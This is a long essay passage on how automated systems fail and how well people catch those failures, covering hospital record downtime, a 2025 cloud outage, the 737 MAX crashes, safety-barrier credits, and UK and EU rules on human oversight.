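In an earlier paper, *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 reports of patient safety events and found 76 that explicitly described a problem during downtime. Thirty-seven involved laboratory orders or results, and 11 involved medication. Staff had often confused patients' identities or failed to pass on clinical information. In 35 of the 76 cases, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff did not follow the one it had. Only 21 reports indicated that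 staff had carried out a procedure successfully.

The 76 reports are about 0.1% of the total, but the records are also rarely down. If they were unavailable for eight hours a year, or about 0.1% of the time, safety events would be as frequent during downtime as at other times. If they were unavailable for two hours, events would be about four times as frequent. Staff also report only some events, and may report fewer when they are working on paper. The 35 cases cannot show that procedures prevent harm, because events that a good procedure prevented would not appear in the database.

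Manual fallback needs its own checks because staff using paper forms must catch errors that a computer might have prevented, such as one patient's result appearing under another's name.

### When automation blocks its own repair

Cloud companies also need people to make repairs by hand, and those repairs can produce queues too. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services lost its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia, one of its largest regions. In its public summary, Amazon traced the fault to the software that maintains the service's entries in DNS, the directory programs use to find addresses on the internet.

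One program writes plans for the directory, and several copies of another program apply them. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new plan with an old one. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan because it was out of date, which removed every address for the regional service. The deletion also left every copy unable to apply a new plan, so engineers had to correct the directory by hand.

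Engineers restored DynamoDB at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. But the system that launches virtual servers for customers depends on DynamoDB, and it had lost contact with many of the physical machines it managed. When the database returned, the launch system tried to contact all of them again. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back in the queue. Amazon calls this congestive collapse. In terms of the formula, the repeated attempts raised *d* and wasted most of *c*, so the queue could not shrink.

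The engineers had no established recovery procedure. Although the original fault was gone, they had to limit incoming work. Doing this and restarting some of the computers cleared the first queue, but they then had to work through a second queue of network updates. Customers could launch servers normally again at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the database had recovered.

### Outages of AI services

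Companies increasingly rely on AI services to write code and handle documents, but there is no sound evidence on how well their staff work when these services go down. The closest study looked at Italy, where ChatGPT became unavailable in spring 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared activity on the code-sharing site GitHub between programmers in Italy and those in other European countries.

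A 2023 paper on Italy's ChatGPT ban covered more than 8,000 GitHub users and found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. A later version, with more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The results changed too much between versions to base a staffing plan on them. The ban also differed from an outage today, because some Italians got round it and programmers then used the chatbot as an optional aid, whereas some companies now have AI agents write most of their code.

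At the software company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. If each developer's output had doubled too, and developers could still work at their old pace without AI, an outage of their AI tools would roughly halve their output. Output could fall further, because they would also be working on code they had not written and might not know well. Companies could measure the drop by switching the tools off for a day and counting the finished work and the errors later found in it.

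### Why losses can exceed gains

Calculating an aircraft's load is a tiny part of an airline's costs, but Delta could not run its schedule without it. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this imbalance across a whole economy, treating production as a set of essential tasks. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is less than one, so doing more of one task cannot easily make up for doing less of another. They call these tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits output.

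Suppose that tasks making up a share *s* of the economy suddenly produce *k* times as much as before, while everyone else carries on as usual. Their production formula implies that total output changes by a factor of

(1 − *s* + *sk*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, Neely (2026) gives an example in which tasks worth 1% of GDP change in productivity. If they become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%. If they become a tenth as productive, output falls by 68% "on impact". The 68% figure corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.2. The size of the loss depends on that value and on whether people and equipment can move to the failing tasks.

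| σ | Gain when the tasks become ten times as productive | Loss when they become a tenth as productive | Loss once people and equipment have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 3% | 3% |

The last column assumes that all workers and machines are interchangeable and can move freely, which is never true in a real outage. The comparison is still useful because manual fallback also moves people to the broken task. With σ at 0.2, the economy would put about 6% of its resources into tasks that used to need 1%, and most of the loss would disappear. Delta's staff did something similar when they calculated loads by hand.

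Both the size and the direction of the asymmetry depend on the model's assumptions, though Neely writes that only the size does. When σ is one, a tenfold gain and a tenfold loss cancel out, and when σ is above one, the gain is proportionally larger. Losses are also bounded, contrary to his title, because output cannot fall by more than 100%.

The model also leaves out the fallback to manual work. Jones and Tonetti assume that once machines take over a task, people never do it again. They consider this plausible because they study periods of ten years or more. An outage lasts hours, though, and people take the task back at once if any of them still have the skill. The formula also has no queue, so output that an outage prevents is lost, whereas most of Delta's passengers still flew later that day.

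How long failures last matters as much as how severe they are. In the harshest row of the table, an economy gains 0.25% while the automated tasks work and loses 68% while they don't, so the automation is worth having only if it is down for less than about 32 hours a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that weak links may delay AI's benefits and bring its risks forward, because damage to a single link can be very costly. His example is someone using a powerful AI system to hack the financial system. Such an attacker could choose which link to break, and a company's plans for ordinary outages might not cover that.

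## Counting on a person as a safety barrier

Designers of a chemical plant or a car have to estimate in advance how well people will respond when the automation fails. If they expect a person to catch most failures, they may build fewer automatic safeguards or accept a less reliable machine, so an overly optimistic estimate makes the system more dangerous than they believe.

### The credit for answering an alarm

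Chemical and oil companies often use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, to estimate how often an accident will happen. An analyst picks an event that could start an accident, such as a failed temperature controller, and estimates its frequency. The analyst then lists the barriers that could stop the accident and gives each one a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. Multiplying the event's frequency by these probabilities gives the expected accident rate. A barrier that fails one time in ten gets one credit, and one that fails one time in a hundred gets two.

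An operator who answers an alarm can count as a safety barrier. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for judging whether the response deserves one credit, meaning a tenfold cut in risk. The tool does not cover a second credit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same threshold. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that cuts the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10 needs more documentation, training and testing than ordinary alarms. If a company claims a larger reduction, the alarm and its operator count as a safety instrumented system and must meet a stricter standard. HSE does not set a figure for operator reliability, because estimating one takes expert knowledge.

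A barrier has to be independent, capable of stopping the accident, kept in working order, and proven to fail as rarely as the analyst claims, according to Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy. For a person, these conditions mean the following:

- The operator must have time to hear the alarm, decide what to do and finish doing it. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017) adds that the action must not leave the operator in harm's way.
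- The operator must have trained for this alarm and must keep practising the response.
- The event that starts the accident must not also disable the alarm. *Role of Alarm System in Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes an example from an international standard, in which an alarm counts because it runs on a different controller from the one that regulates the temperature.

Because barriers must be independent, an analyst also cannot count the same operator as two barriers. If two alarms ring at the same desk, both will go unanswered when the operator has left the room.

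Some companies give operators no credit, partly because human error is hard to measure. An operator who fails one time in ten has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 drills without a failure. A company would need 29 drills in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, and 299 to be confident that it is below 1%. Drills may also overstate the reliability of operators who know that one is coming, as Landman's pilots handled a stall better when they expected it.

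### One accident in a hundred years

If a fault occurs once in ten years and the operator fails to stop it one time in ten, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one accident every 100 years. If the operator fails half the time, the rate rises to one accident every 20 years.

The result also depends on whether the fault can silence the alarm. A broken sensor, for example, may mislead the controller and the alarm together. If *f* is the number of faults per year, *p* the chance that the operator fails after hearing the alarm, and *s* the share of faults that also disable the alarm, the accident rate is

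*f*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*)

| Assumption, with one fault every ten years | Faults that nobody stops | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| The operator fails one time in ten | 10% | 100 years |
| The operator fails half the time | 50% | 20 years |
| The operator fails one time in ten, and one fault in five disables the alarm | 28% | 36 years |
| Every fault disables the alarm | 100% | 10 years |

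In the third row, even a perfect operator would extend the interval to only 50 years, so the company should pay for a separate sensor before spending more on training.

An analyst can also overestimate the barrier's reliability by counting only the operator's chance of failure. *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* points out that the instrument must also work, and the alarm must not have been switched off or suppressed. If the instrument fails 2% of the time, the alarm 1% and the operator 10%, the barrier fails about 13% of the time, or about 21% if two such operators both have to act. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* adds that analysts should consider nuisance alarms and alarm floods, since the operator may be dealing with dozens of other alarms.

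One accident per hazard in a hundred years may be too many, because a company with 50 such hazards would expect an accident every two years. Most serious hazards therefore need several barriers. The risk reductions from these barriers multiply, and the operator's tenfold reduction is only one of them.

### Controllability in cars

Carmakers make a similar judgement using classes instead of credits. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, usually known as ISO 26262, applies to electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles other than mopeds. For each malfunction that could hurt someone, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well people could still avoid harm, a rating called controllability.

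| Class | Meaning | Share of people who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control, or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The person counted on to prevent harm may be someone other than the driver. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. It also says that engineers judge controllability by what average drivers can do, so they must first define an average driver.

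The three ratings together determine how rigorously engineers must develop the system, from level A to level D, the strictest. If a malfunction could kill someone in everyday driving, a C3 rating leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. An engineer who believes that 99% of drivers would cope, when only 85% would, therefore develops the system to level B when it needs level D.

Without testing, it is easy to misjudge how well drivers can handle a fault. When Nilsson and colleagues tested faulty cruise control, 14% of drivers crashed if it did not brake at all and 43% if it braked too weakly, although weak braking looks like the milder fault on paper. Both figures fall in C3. The samples were small, so the complete failure to brake might belong in C2, but weak braking almost certainly does not.

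EE World, an engineering news site, reports that controllability is always rated C3 when a car has no human driver. The rating therefore makes no allowance for a person stepping in, and the machine has to be good enough on its own.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When aircraft makers assess how dangerous a failure would be, they also assume that pilots will respond in a certain way. That assumption proved wrong in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in less than five months.

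The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests found that they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the original version worked:

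1. MCAS could act only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. It started when a sensor showed an angle of attack above a threshold. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from one was enough.
3. It tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they had done so, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

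A single sensor stuck at a high reading could make the aircraft dive repeatedly. Boeing had classed unwanted MCAS movements, whatever their cause, as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less strict design requirements.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a procedure they knew by heart. This procedure, for a runaway stabiliser, includes disconnecting the motor with two cutout switches and then adjusting the stabiliser by hand. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume "immediate action" by the pilot. The House Transportation Committee later reported that the assumed reaction time was four seconds, and that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

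Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would also have set off other warnings. The test pilots therefore had only a dropping nose and a turning trim wheel to explain.

### Three crews

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The captain's and first officer's displays showed different speeds and altitudes, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed.

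Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and MCAS did the same again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew fully corrected all but the last few pushes.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same faulty reading. They also faced a shaking column, conflicting speeds and repeated dives. Their captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and moved the switches to cutout. When he moved them back, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the motor off again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand until they landed.

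After the first crash, the FAA described the symptoms in an emergency directive and told pilots to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off with a left sensor reading 59 degrees too high. The captain only partly corrected the first push. After the second, the pilots discussed the switches and apparently moved them to cutout.

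The Ethiopian crew had now taken the main step in the directive, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief movements by the electric motor, which suggests that someone had reconnected it. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

One of the three crews saved the aircraft. If 90% of crews could handle this fault, two or more failures in three flights would have only about a 3% chance of happening. This test is rough because two of the flights used the same aircraft and the second accident crew had more information than the others, but it is strong evidence against the belief that nearly every crew would manage.

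The NTSB, which worked from preliminary accident reports, made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to:

- make Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a fault, and change the design, procedures or training where needed
- require the same of manufacturers of other large airliners, and alert foreign regulators
- develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write them into its rules
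- set standards for systems that help pilots find the most urgent action among many alerts, and require aircraft to have them

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA required Boeing to resolve a list of design issues before the MAX could return (FAA, 2021). It cleared the aircraft in November 2020 with new software that compares both sensors and leaves MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone. Pilots must also train for such faults in a simulator. These changes are more convincing than the emergency directive because they reduce the need for a rapid rescue, which the directive still relied on. They do not by themselves fix how other aircraft are assessed, which most of the recommendations addressed.

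### "A person is watching, so the system is safe"

People often make Boeing's assumption without any calculation, arguing that someone is supervising the machine. The argument needs five premises, each dependent on the ones before it. If each holds 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones do, the person rescues the system only 77% of the time. To reach the 90% needed for one credit, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

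Relying on a person as a safety barrier assumes that the person will notice the failure. Bainbridge doubted this for displays where little happens, and experiments on monitoring mostly support her. An alarm helps if it works and people believe it. The 737 MAX crews noticed immediately that something was wrong, so their trouble began with the next assumption.

Next, the person has to understand what is wrong. A shaking column suggests a stall, conflicting speeds suggest a blocked probe, and a nose that keeps dropping suggests a runaway stabiliser. Each problem has its own procedure, and the crews had no indication that one sensor had caused all three signs. The captain who saved his aircraft went through three checklists.

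Whether someone has enough time to respond depends as much on the system as on the person. Engineers can give people more time by detecting problems earlier or making the failure develop more slowly. They also have to plan for the slowest people, not the average.

The fourth premise is that the person will be able to act. Skills fade, and a correct action can fail for physical reasons. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and using the switches disconnected the motor, which was the easiest way to rebalance it.

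Finally, the person must have the authority to intervene and be free in practice to use it. An operator whose manager complains about every needless shutdown may wait until they are certain one is needed. A reviewer who has to write a justification each time they reject a computer's decision will probably reject fewer.

Even if all five premises hold, a 90% chance of rescue makes a system safe only if faults are rare enough and nobody removed another barrier because a person was there. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and how the car's factory-fitted safety features were switched off while that software was driving. The driver was meant to be an extra safeguard, but in practice she had replaced those features, which would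 probably have stopped the car in time.

### The case for keeping a person

The best defence of human oversight is consistent with most of this, because it is only that a person improves a system that already has other barriers. An operator who fails half the time still halves the number of accidents. Removing that operator for being unreliable would double the number, unless something better replaced him.

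People also tend to fail for different reasons than machines do, so it is useful to combine them. The three computers in a voting system may share a programming error, but a person checking the result is unlikely to make the same mistake. The Lion Air captain did not need to know that MCAS existed to notice that the aircraft was trimming itself and to stop it. At Three Mile Island, the supervisor had the leak closed when the automatic systems had not closed it. Engineers cannot write an automatic response to a failure they have not thought of, but a person can sometimes improvise one.

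Keeping a person involved also has a benefit unrelated to failure rates. When a computer recommends refusing someone a job or a visa, a person who can answer questions and reverse the decision gives the applicant a way to challenge it, which an accurate machine alone does not.

Anyone who defends using a person as a safety barrier has to count the harm people do by intervening. In the example with one fault every ten years, an operator who stops half the faults prevents five accidents a century. If he also causes more than five a century by interfering with a system that was working properly, the plant would be safer without him. The operators at Three Mile Island did this kind of harm when they cut back the emergency cooling. Cases of both rescue and harmful intervention are easy to find, so a company has to record how often each happens, including near misses that ended well. Few experiments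 in this field measure both.

Human oversight works best when the person has time to act, can see information the machine does not depend on, and can stop the system without creating a new danger. It is weakest when a fast system fails without warning and the person can see it only through the system's own display.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who is a poor safety barrier may still be useful to a company as someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, then at the Data & Society Research Institute, called this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal responsibility for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the technology.

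Her first case is Three Mile Island. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, and the presidential commission also stressed the operators' mistakes. Yet the control room had misled them, and managers had tolerated recurring problems with the pipes for weeks.

Elish sees the same pattern in coverage of Air France 447. American news reports stressed that the pilots had lost control of the situation, and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about icing in the probes and had begun replacing them. She argues that certification encourages this. An autopilot that disconnects and gives the pilot the specified time to take over counts as having worked correctly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

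The Therac-25 is her counterexample, because newspapers blamed the computer for its radiation overdoses. She suggests they did so partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer, and partly because the operators could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. The 737 MAX does not fit the pattern neatly either, since investigators soon began examining Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB said that its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

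Elish does not claim that operators are never at fault, and she accepts that highly automated systems have made flying much safer. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their coverage, mostly in the United States, so it can show that misplaced blame happens but not how often. Calling blame misplaced also requires judging who deserved it. The Air France pilot held the nose up through a stall, and a badly designed cockpit can explain that without removing all his responsibility.

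If a company expects the operator to take the blame for an accident, it has less reason to pay for an earlier warning or a second sensor that might prevent one. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Who answers after a handover

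Elish wrote about public blame, but lawmakers can decide in advance where legal responsibility lies. Two recent laws approach this differently.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. Each must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how it drives, according to the law firm SHMA. The person who sits ready to take over is the "user-in-charge". Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, the user commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives while the system is driving. The user is still liable for other things, such as being unfit to drive or deliberately tampering with the car so that the system works where it should not.

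Responsibility returns to the user through a transition demand, which is a timed takeover request, as the road-safety body PACTS (2024) explains. The rules work as follows:

1. Until the demand comes, the user is immune, even if the car fails silently and the user does not notice.
2. During the transition period after the demand, the user is still immune.
3. When the period ends, so does the immunity, whether or not the user has taken over. An exception applies if the vehicle is in breach of certain requirements of its authorisation.
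4. If the user takes over and a crash follows from something the car did earlier, the user stays immune unless their own driving fell below that of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances".

The fourth rule protects someone who regains control a second before an unavoidable collision, the position in which Elish would expect a person to become a crumple zone. But the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, so a case could depend on the car's records.

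The third rule is harder on drivers who are slow to take over. If the transition period were 10 seconds, about 3 drivers in 1,000 would need longer in the lognormal example of takeover times. In a million takeover demands, nearly 3,000 drivers would therefore lose their immunity and could be prosecuted if the car then did something dangerous, though a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. The risk of injustice depends on how long the period is and whether the car can stop safely when nobody responds.

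The immunity also applies only to authorised systems, so it does not protect drivers who supervise a partly automated car, like those in the Chalmers experiment.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act does not set a moment of handover. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers several of the five premises. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system in a safe state. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the machine recommends. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

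Article 14 does not specify how much time an overseer should have, though a regulator could argue that effective oversight requires enough of it. Effectiveness is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists, which may miss whether oversight works, with experiments using real overseers, which are expensive. The most direct test would be to plant errors and see whether overseers catch them, as simulator studies have done.

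Article 14 places duties on organisations but does not settle whether an individual overseer is liable for a missed error. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that how closely people followed the instructions for use will matter if a system causes harm. An employer could therefore blame an employee who approved a bad decision, and the employee could answer that nobody could have overseen the system.

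| | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Authorised self-driving vehicles | High-risk AI systems, for example in recruitment, education and border control |
| Who is responsible while the system works | The authorised self-driving entity | The organisations that supply and use the system |
| What changes the person's position | The end of the transition period | Article 14 sets no such moment |
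| A silent failure | The user keeps the immunity | The design must help overseers detect it |

Neither set of rules is fully in effect. The British provisions did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety law.

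Even after the new dates, the many systems already on the market will have to comply only if their makers change the design significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Machinery will get its own oversight requirements under separate legislation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Until these rules apply, an employee told to watch a high-risk AI system in Europe cannot rely on Article 14 to ensure that its maker gave them a realistic chance of catching its mistakes.
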